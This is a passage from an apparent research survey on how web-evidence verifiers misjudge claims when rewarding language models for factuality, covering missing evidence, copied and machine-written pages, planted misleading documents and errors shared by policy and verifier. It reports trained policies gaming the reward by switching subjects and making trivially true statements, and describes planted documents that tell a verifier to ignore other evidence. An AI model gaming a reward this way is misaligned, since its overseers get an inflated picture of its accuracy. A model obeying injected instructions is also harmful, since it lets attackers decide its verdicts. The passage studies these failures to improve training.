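Penalising missing evidence separates true claims from false ones best here because the false claims lacked evidence more often. This makes sense, since web pages rarely mention something a model has made up. If true claims lacked evidence more often, the same penalty would separate them worst. This could happen when the false claims are popular misconceptions that many pages correct.

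Another way to avoid penalizing claims for missing evidence is to leave them out of the count. In this example, all the remaining verdicts would be right, but the policy would not be penalized for 76 of the 159 false claims. It could then fill an answer with details too obscure to check.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested a reward that penalises only contradictions. A response earns 1 if the verifier finds no conflict with the retrieved documents and 0 if it finds any. They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and, for comparison, with a VeriScore reward. The share of biography claims without support fell from 76% to 46% with the contradiction reward and to 52% with VeriScore. But the two rewards also differ in how they score a response, because the contradiction reward gives the whole response a single pass or fail, while VeriScore checks each claim.

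In a closer comparison, Chen, Asai and colleagues kept VeriScore's separate claims but rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. When all the retrieved documents are irrelevant, every response gets the same reward, so GRPO makes no update based on bad evidence. However, the policy learned to increase its reward by making correct but less relevant statements, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell. The researchers did not test partial credit for missing evidence.

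A reward that treats the two labels differently needs a verifier that can distinguish them. In Wang and colleagues' 2023 tests, ChatGPT and Llama 2 had an F1 score of only about 0.1 for recognising evidence that refutes a claim. Niwa and colleagues' results suggest that newer models are much better at this, at least when they are given the right passage.

### Which facts lack evidence

Missing evidence causes systematic errors because some subjects are much better documented than others. Documentation varies by language, for example. *FactNet* (2026) collects facts from Wikipedia in 316 languages as of November 2025. The 71 languages with at least 100,000 articles account for 84.3% of its facts, and the 151 with fewer than 10,000 account for 2.9%. An average language in the first group therefore has about 60 times as many facts as one in the second.

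Shafayat and colleagues measured how such differences affect a factuality score. They took 157 people whose biographies human annotators had already checked, and replaced each person's English Wikipedia article with a translated article from another language. The scores were fairly close to the human scores for French, Spanish and German, but further off for Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic. The error shrank roughly in proportion to article length. Combining articles from several Asian languages reduced it to about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the error for a single European language.

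Translation is probably not the main cause. In a separate test, Shafayat and colleagues translated the biographies instead of the source, and the average score stayed within 0.04 of the human annotators' average. But the comparison favours English, because the annotators used English Wikipedia as their reference. For a politician with a long Korean article and no English one, an English-only verifier would be missing more evidence.

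The verdict model may also misread text more often in some languages than in others. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) warns about this and calls for human labels in more languages. Without those labels, it is hard to tell whether a true claim was rejected because the evidence lacked the fact or because the model misread the evidence.

Regional comparisons have a similar problem. In Shafayat and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, biographies of national leaders from North America and Europe scored higher than those of leaders from other regions. The biographies were checked against English Wikipedia, so less detailed articles about the other leaders could account for part of the gap.

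The evidence on popularity is less direct. Wang and colleagues describe the 125 true claims that needed a manual search as specialist knowledge or information little known outside a particular country, region, company or individual's circle. This suggests that β is higher for obscure subjects, but neither they nor Amatya and colleagues report β by popularity.

Direct evidence on recency is also scarce. In Niwa and colleagues' benchmark, 46% of the questions, such as whether the Apple Vision Pro has a Formula 1 app, have answers that can change over time. Telling six models the date for which a claim should hold changed macro-F1 by up to 0.06, a statistically significant change for three of them. But the researchers also collected the evidence on that date, so the result doesn't show how often an old page leads to a wrong verdict.

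### The expected effect on the policy

If a reward penalises missing evidence, we would expect the policy to drop true but obscure details and say more about well-documented subjects. Under GRPO, an obscure subject alone does not put an answer at a disadvantage, because all the answers in a group are about the same person. But once the verifier can confirm some claims, an answer limited to those claims will score higher than one that adds true but undocumented details, as in the Ilves example.

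The policy can't choose the prompt, but it can change the subject, as it did when asked about Diego Suarez. Amatya and colleagues give more examples from that run, which left out the reward's relevance term:

| Person in the prompt | What the answer described instead | Factuality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shaolin, a humorist | The Shaolin Temple | 0.84 |
| Alexandre Hohagen | The origins of his names | 0.75 |
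| Kubota Beisen | Japanese art and better-known artists such as Hokusai | 0.74 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | The soprano Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

These answers earned a high reward, but they don't show that training made such changes of subject more common. In the later run with the full reward, 36% of the biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, which was the bottom of the 36–46% range for methods that produced long answers.

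The Wikipedia comparison also hints that the model moved towards better-documented facts. After FactGRPO training, a larger share of its claims had support in the person's Wikipedia article, but the share with web support did not rise. However, Amatya and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model little beyond the earlier supervised training, so the reward may not be the cause.

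The number of supported claims doesn't settle the question either. It rose from 30.7 to 36.9 per answer on fact-seeking instructions in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' original experiment, but fell from 20.0 to 18.1 in Amatya and colleagues' first reproduction, which used about a tenth of the training steps. The total could rise even if the policy lost obscure facts, as long as it added enough well-documented ones.

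Chen, Asai and colleagues report that their contradiction reward cut the number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. They conclude that the policy removed uncertain statements and kept the facts it had learned. But the counts of correct claims come from an automatic verifier, which marked true claims as incorrect when it had no evidence for them. The number of claims marked incorrect fell by about 16 per biography. If one in five of those was true but undocumented, the policy dropped about three true claims per biography that were never included in the count of correct claims.

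They also discarded training prompts for which they found fewer than three documents, so their policy had little practice on the least documented subjects. The model they trained with the VeriScore reward tended to replace informative details with trivially true general statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2. It may have learned to avoid undocumented facts, or to avoid details because it often got them wrong.

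None of these training studies sorted true claims by how well documented they were, so none measured the predicted shift directly. To measure it, researchers could sample answers to the same prompts before and after training, identify the true claims through manual searches, and compare how many independent sources mention each one.

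## False claims accepted because web evidence repeats them

A verifier can also find evidence, read it correctly, and still be wrong because the evidence is mistaken. Suppose Marta Ilves published her memoir in 2009, but an online profile gives the year as 2011 and other sites copy it. A verifier that finds those pages will accept 2011 and probably reject 2009, so one mistake causes both a false support and a false refute. A biography with the wrong year then receives a higher reward than an otherwise identical one with the right year.

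The VeriScore audit would have counted accepting a false claim as correct if web evidence repeated the claim. The earlier calculation for biographies counted 422 of every 1,000 claims as both true and accepted. If one in twenty of those was false but supported by a mistaken web page, α would be 0.08 instead of 0.03. Nobody has measured the real share of such claims in factuality training. The experiments below come from fact-checking, question answering and web search, and none trained a policy on the resulting verdicts.

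### How the web comes to support a false claim

Some false claims are popular misconceptions, and a search may return only pages that repeat them. One question in Niwa and colleagues' benchmark is about the idea that drinking baking soda cures cancer. In answer to another question, a model stated that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, when it is free, though in that case the annotators found a page with the correct information.

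Other errors spread by copying, as the memoir's date did. Satire and fiction can mislead a verifier that sees only a title, a link and a snippet, because the snippet may leave out the signs that the text is a joke or a story. None of the experiments below isolates satire or fiction, so their contribution to α is unknown.

Outdated pages can also support claims that are no longer true. Verdict models differ in how much weight they give to time. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave language models conflicting reports about invented events. Changing when the events happened shifted the models' choices by 17 to 100 percentage points across the twelve models with usable results. Changing only the order of the text shifted the choices of two models by about 40 points. If a verifier is this sensitive to order, the ranking of search results could determine whether it relies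 on the old page or the new one.

Finally, language models write some of the pages that a search returns, and those pages may contain the models' own errors.

### Experiments with planted evidence

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, tested how much wrong evidence changes verdicts by replacing some of the evidence with misleading documents and leaving the claims unchanged. They used 638 claims about politics, celebrities, medicine, science, history and everyday life. Human annotators had labelled each claim true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain. For each claim, a verifier received three documents, of which zero to three were misleading.

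The researchers made four kinds of misleading documents: fluent false passages, passages written to push the verifier towards a chosen label, passages containing an instruction to ignore the other evidence, and real articles with a decisive detail changed, such as a date, a name or a drug dose. The altered articles did the most damage on average, and they also most resemble ordinary errors that spread from site to site.

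The experiment tested four verifiers, each with two language models. One prompted the model directly for a verdict, RAFTS wrote arguments for and against the claim, SAFE checked individual facts, and STEEL assessed the evidence in stages. The table gives the percentage of claims that received exactly the right label when the misleading documents were altered articles.

| Verifier and model | None altered | One of three | Two of three | All three |
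|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.7 | 39.2 | 30.4 | 8.8 |
| Direct, GPT-5.4 | 50.2 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
| RAFTS, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.8 | 31.5 | 26.5 | 12.2 |
| RAFTS, GPT-5.4 | 51.7 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| SAFE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.2 | 27.1 | 16.6 | 5.6 |
| SAFE, GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| STEEL, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.5 | 30.6 | 22.7 | 9.4 |
| STEEL, GPT-5.4 | 53.9 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 6.3 |

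One altered article cut the accuracy of SAFE with GPT-5.4 by about two thirds, even though the other two documents were genuine. Checking smaller claims helped only a little. On 355 parts of compound claims, which are closer to the atomic claims used in factuality training, the same verifier's accuracy fell from 77.7% to 48.7% with one altered article and to 24.2% with three.

These figures are not false-support rates, because the altered articles also made true claims look false, and a verifier lost credit for answering "mostly false" when the right label was "false". The experiment also doesn't measure how often such errors occur in practice, because the researchers planted every misleading document. It does show that a verifier can fail badly when one in three of its documents is wrong.

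### Why ten agreeing pages may count as one

A verifier that reads ten search results is safer than one that reads three only if the errors in those pages arose independently. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a rule for grouping pages by "evidence root", the place where the information originated. Reposts, newswire copies and paraphrases of one article share a root. Two reporters who separately gather facts about the same event provide two roots.

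Suppose an original page has a 20% chance of containing a particular false claim, and its copies contain the claim whenever the original does. A simple verifier accepts a claim if at least six of ten pages contain it.

| Where the ten pages came from | Chance of accepting the false claim (α) |
|---|---|
| Ten independent pages | 0.006 |
| Five independent pages, each copied once | 0.058 |
| One page copied five times, plus four independent pages | 0.20 |
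| One page copied nine times | 0.20 |

When all ten pages come from the same source, the verifier is no less likely to accept a false claim than if it had read only one. The risk is the same in the third row, because one original and its five copies are enough to decide the verdict, whatever the other four pages contain.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment that combined 16 reports into an estimate with a range of uncertainty. When all 16 came from one original source, the range contained the right answer 40% of the time if the method treated the reports as independent, and 86% of the time if it tracked where they came from. The difference disappeared when each report had its own original source.

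Counting the original sources behind a claim is harder than counting the pages that repeat it. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, point out that two articles can share a source for one claim and have separate sources for another. They also prove that text alone can't always reveal which pages share a source, because copied and independent pages may be worded identically. Removing copies also would not correct a misconception that separate sources share, as when ten writers who have never read each other's work all believe it.

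### What makes evidence convincing to a model

Real verifiers don't use a six-out-of-ten rule. VeriScore's verdict model receives all the search results together, so the effect of copied claims depends on how the model weighs those results.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested which sources 13 open-weight models favour when evidence conflicts. They wrote two tables that described the same fictional person, product or event but differed in one detail, attributed each table to a source, and asked the models which detail was correct. The models favoured government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. These preferences would help a verifier when official sources are right, but could also lead it to accept a misconception printed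 in a popular newspaper.

Repetition could reverse these preferences. Schuster and colleagues set a government source against social media users in three ways:

| Evidence on the social media side | Average shift from the original preference, in points |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two different users | 34 |
| Two copies of the table, both from the same user | 30 |
| One copy of the table, naming both users | 6 |

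Schuster and colleagues found that seeing the text twice influenced models much more than learning that a second person agreed with it. Telling the models to judge the sources and disregard repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model and telling it to consider credibility cut the effect by up to 79%. However, the study measured probabilities on multiple-choice questions and did not let the models reason first, so a verifier that reasons before its verdict could behave differently.

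How a system divides up its evidence can also affect a model's answer. Liu and colleagues gave four small models 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four. Using four records raised the probability of the answer the text supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. VeriScore presents each search result separately, so ten copies of one article would appear as ten pieces of evidence.

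Larger models do not reliably solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also varied whether reports rested on independent evidence, which shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol followed the source with the better record in every case, which may have prevented independence from affecting its choices. A web verifier rarely has such a record.

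The wording of copies may matter too. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), when Llama-3.1-70b faced conflicting evidence, additional paraphrases lost influence faster than additional distinct documents. In smaller models, paraphrases were sometimes more persuasive than distinct documents.

Some systems are designed to trust sources that agree. *MultiRAG* (2025) gives a group of sources higher confidence when their contents are similar, and then considers each source's authority and past reliability. Its first stage could therefore give copied errors a high score. Researchers could test a particular verifier for this weakness with a comparison from *GraphEcho* (2026), which measures how much a model's confidence in a claim rises when the number of paths to one source increases from one to five, and how much more it rises when the five paths lead to five sources. If a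 verifier handles copies well, the first increase should be small.

### Machine-written pages in search results

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked for machine-written text in the sources cited by four AI search engines. They submitted 712 questions on politics, health and the environment and collected the text of 19,154 cited pages. The detection program Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

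The true share may be higher, because Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts but missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing machine-written news. However, machine-written pages are not necessarily false, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the pages were accurate. They also studied pages cited by AI search engines, which may differ from the ordinary Google results that VeriScore receives.

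Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured accuracy in a simulation with 1,000 questions. For each question, they started with ten real web pages and added as many as twenty written by GPT-5-nano. When two thirds of the available pages were machine-written, they filled about 80% of the top ten results, yet the accuracy of the answers stayed between 68% and 71% throughout. Another language model, which compared the pages with reference answers, judged that 67% of the machine-written pages contained the correct answer, compared with 52% of the real ones.

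GPT-5-nano wrote the new pages by combining real ones, so most of the top ten results were rewritten versions of the same few originals. If an original contained an error, several new pages could repeat it in different words, and the false claim would appear to have broad support in the verifier's search results. Average accuracy could stay high even as such errors became harder to detect.

Yu and colleagues also tested pages with deliberately altered facts. These pages made up 14–24% of the top ten results under a standard keyword-based ranking method, while ranking by a language model removed almost all of them. Answer accuracy with keyword ranking fell from 68% to 66%, and the model writing the answers rarely cited the altered pages. Altered articles were much more harmful in the GPE experiment. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues' altered pages were invented articles competing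 with ten real ones, while the most damaging documents in GPE were edited versions of real articles and made up at least a third of the evidence.

### Could a policy's own text return as evidence?

If people publish a policy's answers online, a verifier might later find them and use them to confirm the same policy's claims. This can't easily happen within one training run, because the sampled answers normally go to the verifier and not to the web. Chen, Asai and colleagues ruled it out by collecting their evidence before training began. The problem is more plausible across versions of a model, if text from one version is online when a later one is trained.

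Several things would have to happen for this to affect training, and the evidence for them varies:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Machine-written text reaches the web and appears in search results | Allaham and Diakopoulos found it among the pages that AI search engines cite, within the limits of the detector |
| It makes up most of the results for a question | Yu and colleagues produced this in a simulation |
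| The text contains an error that the policy also makes | Plausible, but nobody has traced one |
| The verifier accepts the error because of that text | Planted documents change verdicts, but nobody has tested a policy's own published text |
| Training makes the policy repeat the error more often | Untested |

The web page supporting a false claim could come from a model other than the policy being trained, even another company's, because language models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. The verifier may have learned the same mistake too, which would make it hard to tell whether the page changed its verdict. Researchers could test this by running the verifier on the same claims with and without the machine-written pages.

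One precaution would be to search only pages published before the first version of the policy was released. This would exclude the policy's own text, but also evidence for later events.

### Approved sources and the coverage they lose

Another option is to restrict which sites can supply evidence. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the trade-off this involves. A service can trust a curated collection, but no collection covers every question, and the open web covers almost anything but varies in quality.

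Niwa and colleagues chose a middle course, searching the web but keeping only results from 1,397 approved domains. Their list has four parts:

- Japanese domains reserved for government bodies, universities, companies and other registered organisations
- 73 members of the national newspaper association, including broadcasters and publishers
- the websites of 1,029 companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange
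- 322 domains that Japanese Wikipedia cites at least twice in articles on subjects such as politics and disasters

They left out blogs and microblogs because it is often unclear who is responsible for the content. They also removed two fact-checking sites because a model could copy a verdict from an article there without judging any evidence. Removing fact-checking sites makes sense for a benchmark but could be a mistake in training, because a fact-checking article may be the only page that corrects a popular misconception. Without that article, the verifier would be left with the pages that repeat the misconception.

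Approval also applies to whole domains, so it can't separate a site's accurate pages from its inaccurate ones. If a company's domain is approved, for example, its claims about its own products would pass. Ranking sources by a reliability score is more flexible, but *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that this gave worse results than ordinary search for some queries. The scores also depend on labels that a misleading site could fake.

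Niwa and colleagues did not repeat their searches on the open web, so the amount of coverage they lost is unknown. Two findings suggest indirectly that they lost some. In a pilot study, the annotators needed sources beyond the official and media sites, so the researchers added the company and Wikipedia groups. Many claims remained unsettled even with the longer list, although some would probably have remained unsettled on the open web too.

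If the reward is 1 for supported claims and 0 for all others, the average true claim receives 1 − β and the average false claim receives α. The gap between them is 1 − α − β, so restricting sources widens it only if α falls by more than β rises. If α is about 0.08, as in the example at the start of this section, even a perfect restriction could widen the gap by at most 0.08. In tests by Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, switching from web pages to Wikipedia raised β without lowering α. Much of their α probably came from GPT-3.5-Turbo misreading the evidence, which better sources would not fix, so a restriction might help more with a stronger verdict model. It could also help more than this average suggests if it removed wrong "supported" verdicts that the policy would otherwise learn to exploit.

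## Errors that the policy and its verifier share

A wrong verdict can also come from the verifier's parametric knowledge, or memory (the facts and misconceptions its language model learned from training text). The policy probably learned from much of the same text. If both models associate the name Marta Ilves with Estonia, the policy will tend to make a false claim linking her to Estonia, and the verifier will tend to accept it.

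### How memory affects a verdict

A verdict model's memory affects its verdicts most when the search results contain little evidence about the claim. Suppose ten results describe Ilves's buildings but none gives her nationality. Under VeriScore's rules, the claim that she is Estonian is inconclusive, but the model may accept it anyway because it sounds right. Memory can also override evidence, as when the verifier in the original example accepted "Estonian" despite search results about a Finnish architect.

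A false claim from the policy can also bias the search for evidence. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the Google query, and searching for "Marta Ilves is an Estonian architect" favours pages about Estonian architects, or about an Estonian with a similar name, in a way that searching for "Marta Ilves nationality" would not. The audit of VeriScore can't show how often this changes a verdict, because the annotators saw the same search results as the verifier. Chen, Asai and colleagues avoided the problem by searching with a reference answer instead of the policy's claims.

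Relying on memory sometimes helps a verifier. In the GPE experiment, planted articles misled verifiers that followed the evidence, and a verifier that relied on a correct fact in its memory might have avoided the error.

In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) tried to tie verdicts more closely to the evidence. SEVA is a verifier with 3 billion parameters. Given a claim and a source document, it matches parts of the claim to parts of the source and cites the source at each step of its reasoning before giving a label. On 400 claims from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, it had a macro-F1 of 82.7 out of 100, compared with 48.6 for GPT-4o-mini. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the citation requirement and say that GPT-4o-mini relies on memory when a claim sounds right. GPT-4o-mini did better than SEVA on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia facts, scoring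 91.0 to SEVA's 84.9, which fits this explanation because memory should help with such claims.

However, the citations may not explain the 34-point gap. Yuan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to use SEVA's output format, so it was supposed to cite the source too. SEVA's training reward checked only that the citation field contained at least five characters, not that the words came from the source. SEVA also rejects too many claims, which Yuan and colleagues say helps its score on TruthfulQA, where about half the claims are unsupported. They did not test the same model with and without citations, so we don't know how much citing sources contributed.

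### What a shared error does to the reward

Error correlation measures how far two models tend to be wrong about the same things. For each claim, record a 1 if a model is wrong and a 0 if it is right, then correlate the two models' records:

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and p₁₂ is the share of claims that both get wrong. If each model is wrong on 10% of claims and the errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% and φ is 0. If both are instead wrong on 5%, φ is 0.44.

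Suppose a policy makes 1,000 claims, 20% of them false, and the verifier accepts every true claim. The verifier accepts 5% of false claims on average, but 40% of the kind of false claim this policy tends to make.

| False claims the verifier checks | α | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical false claims | 0.05 | 10 of 200 | 1.2% |
| The policy's own false claims | 0.40 | 80 of 200 | 9.1% |

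An audit that took its false claims from a general benchmark would measure an α of 0.05, but the α during the policy's training would be 0.40. Researchers have to audit the policy's own claims to measure the second figure.

The effect on training also depends on how consistently the policy makes the mistake. If all eight biographies in a GRPO group call Ilves Estonian, accepting the claim raises every reward equally and has no effect on the advantages. Suppose instead that six say "Estonian" and two say "Finnish", and that each biography has four other claims, all true and accepted. A verifier that makes the policy's usual mistake accepts "Estonian" and rejects "Finnish", so the six get a reward of 1.0 and the two get 0.8. The advantages are +0.58 for "Estonian" and −1.73 for "Finnish". A correct verifier would have given −0.58 and +1.73, and the policy could have learned the right nationality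 from the two correct biographies. The shared error instead trains it to avoid that answer.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to count how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
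|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of the agreement beyond what random choice would produce may come from the questions and not from similarities between the models.

More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts about 74% agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A shared company added only 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, a shared company added 7 points, a shared base architecture added 8, and higher accuracy added 5. Choosing a verifier from another company may therefore remove only a small part of the shared error, especially when both models are strong.

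Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because wrong answers they shared with it counted as correct. A claim verifier that relied on memory would probably inflate a weaker policy's scores in the same way.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this kind of judging more directly. Nine language models judged free-text answers from 39 models to up to 8,707 difficult questions, using only their own knowledge. The researchers compared the scores with a measure of similarity called CAPA, which they calculated from multiple-choice versions of the questions:

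CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA adjusts for the agreement expected by chance between two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared, so a high CAPA doesn't simply mean that both models are usually right. Unlike φ, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

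Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this reflects accuracy, since strong models resemble strong judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. It was lowest for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used to judge claims. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

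These judges had no evidence to read, so the results show what can happen when a verifier relies on memory, but not how often a verifier with search results does so.

### The effective number of judges

Error correlation also reduces what several judges can add to one. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ̄, their effective number is:

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ̄]

This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much from sample to sample as that of the actual judges. Nine judges count as nine when φ̄ is 0 and as one when φ̄ is 1.

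*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine models from seven families correlate on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had small open models and more recent frontier models judge which of two responses was better.

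| Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's task is close to the verdict step of claim checking, and the text supplies what a judge needs, so remembered facts should matter less than in Goel and colleagues' test. The judges still made many of the same mistakes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared errors, the judges labelled something a contradiction when it was not. In claim checking, some errors of that kind would be false refutes.

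Disputed labels may explain part of the measured correlation, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 annotators as correct and deliberately included many items on which they disagreed. But differences in how much the annotators disagreed explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

The three frontier models in Hossain and colleagues' study were 91–93% accurate, yet they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent errors would predict. At those error rates, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one model is wrong, another is wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were unrelated. The correlation between a frontier model and an open one was only 0.07. This suggests that a small open policy may share fewer errors with a frontier verifier than a frontier policy would, although judging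 which response is better is a different task from checking claims. (Panels of verifiers are one possible remedy, and the same correlations limit how much they can help.)

### Evidence from training

These measurements don't show how shared errors affect a policy during training. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned stronger models on labels from weaker ones. Across 12 pairs of models, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. This was supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, but it suggests that a model learns less from a supervisor that makes the same mistakes.

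Gupta and Joshi describe a closer test from mathematics, in which researchers used the model's wrong answers as reference answers. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong in this way, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction designed for random verifier errors did not help, even when given the true error rates. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment in factuality training, where the wrong labels would be "supported" verdicts on false claims that the policy already tends to make.

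### A reward from the model's own knowledge

The limiting case is a reward that comes from the policy's own knowledge, so that the policy and the verifier share nearly all their errors. The method called KLCF comes close. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it prepares the reward before training:

1. The base model, from which the policy starts, answers each prompt eight times.
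2. A verifier checks the claims in these answers against Wikipedia.
3. The most important supported claims become a checklist, with about ten items per prompt.
4. A small reward model learns from the supported and refuted claims to score a claim without any evidence.

During training, the policy earns reward for covering the checklist without contradicting it, and for making other claims that the reward model scores as true. This stage involves no searches.

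Li and colleagues give several reasons for this design. It scores a response in about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for VeriScore when both run their steps in parallel. The checklist also rewards a policy for stating what it has learned, whereas rewards based only on the share of supported claims train it to say less. Finally, they argue that reinforcement learning mainly brings out knowledge a model already has, so training should make the policy state what it has learned and nothing more, even if some of it is wrong. They call this a trade-off between honesty and correctness.

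The paper acknowledges that its method could reinforce the base model's mistakes, and it uses the Wikipedia labels to reduce that risk. The labels help when Wikipedia contradicts a false claim. Claims that Wikipedia doesn't settle are left out of the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to score similar claims without having seen labels for them.

Self-Eval-P(True), one of the methods compared with KLCF, is a purer case of shared error because it uses the model's own estimate of whether a claim is true. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. The recall column measures how close each answer comes to 64 supported claims.

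| Training | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 0.685 | 0.614 |
| Self-Eval-P(True) | 52.0% | 0.718 | 0.232 |
| GRPO with FActScore as the reward | 54.8% | 0.690 | 0.634 |
| KLCF | 61.2% | 0.704 | 0.776 |

The model's own judgement improved precision, possibly because the model can recognise some of its guesses. That judgement should help much less with false claims the model is confident about, and the averages don't show whether such claims became more common. Recall also fell sharply, so much of the gain in precision may have come from making fewer claims.

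KLCF did better than the FActScore reward, which searched for evidence, but KLCF also rewards coverage and the FActScore reward does not. The comparison therefore doesn't show that internal knowledge is the better source of verdicts. The evaluator could also share the policy's errors, because Li and colleagues extracted and checked claims with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is from the same family as the policy. A false claim that both models learned as true could raise the score, although the evaluator also had retrieved text to check it against.

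### What retrieval removes and what it leaves

Retrieval removes a shared error when the search finds a page that contradicts the false claim and the verdict model bases its verdict on that page. How much error remains depends on what the verifier does when the search finds nothing.

The table below continues the example of 1,000 claims. It uses the rates of missing evidence from Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues' benchmark, which are 26% for true claims and 48% for false ones. It assumes that the verifier never misreads evidence and that, when judging from memory, it accepts all true claims and 40% of the policy's false ones.

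| Basis for the verdict | α | β | Share of accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.40 | 0 | 9.1% |
| Evidence if found, otherwise memory | 0.19 | 0 | 4.6% |
| Evidence if found, otherwise reject | 0 | 0.26 | 0% |

Falling back on memory gives a higher Youden's J than rejecting claims without evidence (0.81 versus 0.74), but all of its remaining errors are false claims that both models treat as plausible, and these are likely to recur during training. Real verdict models would also reject some true claims from memory, which would reduce the advantage.

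The audit of VeriScore suggests that strict rules can largely keep a verifier from relying on memory. Annotators confirmed 97% of the verdict model's acceptances. If the model had often accepted the policies' plausible mistakes on thin evidence, the annotators would have chosen "cannot tell" for many of them. The legal citation checker also had text to read, yet annotators confirmed only 69% of its acceptances, so providing evidence is not enough by itself.

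Retrieval does not prevent two models from misreading a passage in the same way, as Kohli's judges often did. It also can't correct a search that starts from the policy's mistake. If web pages repeat a misconception that both models learned from similar pages, retrieval can't correct that either.

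## Errors in splitting a response into claims

An extractor can leave out a statement from the response, change its meaning or list it twice. Better evidence and better verdict models can't fix these errors. α and β don't measure them either, because both rates are calculated from the claims on the list. A verifier with both rates at zero could therefore still reward the wrong answer.

### Six errors in one sentence

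Suppose a biography of the invented architect Marta Ilves contains this sentence: "Because her library in Tartu won a prize, she got the job of designing one of Helsinki's largest schools." Ilves designed both buildings, and the library won a prize, but the prize came after the school, so the "because" is false. A good claim list would have three items: the library won a prize, Ilves designed one of Helsinki's largest schools, and the prize led to the school commission. With correct verdicts, the sentence scores two out of three.

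| Error | What the extractor lists | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Only the claim about the library | The school and the "because" go unchecked |
| Invention | "Ilves won a prize for a school in Helsinki" | The policy loses credit for something it never wrote |
| Splitting too far | The three good claims, plus "Helsinki has schools" and "Tartu has a library" | Trivial claims dilute the false one |
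| Unclear pronoun | "She designed one of Helsinki's largest schools" | The search can't tell who "she" is, so a true claim may fail |
| Lost qualifier | "Ilves designed Helsinki's largest school" | A true claim becomes false |
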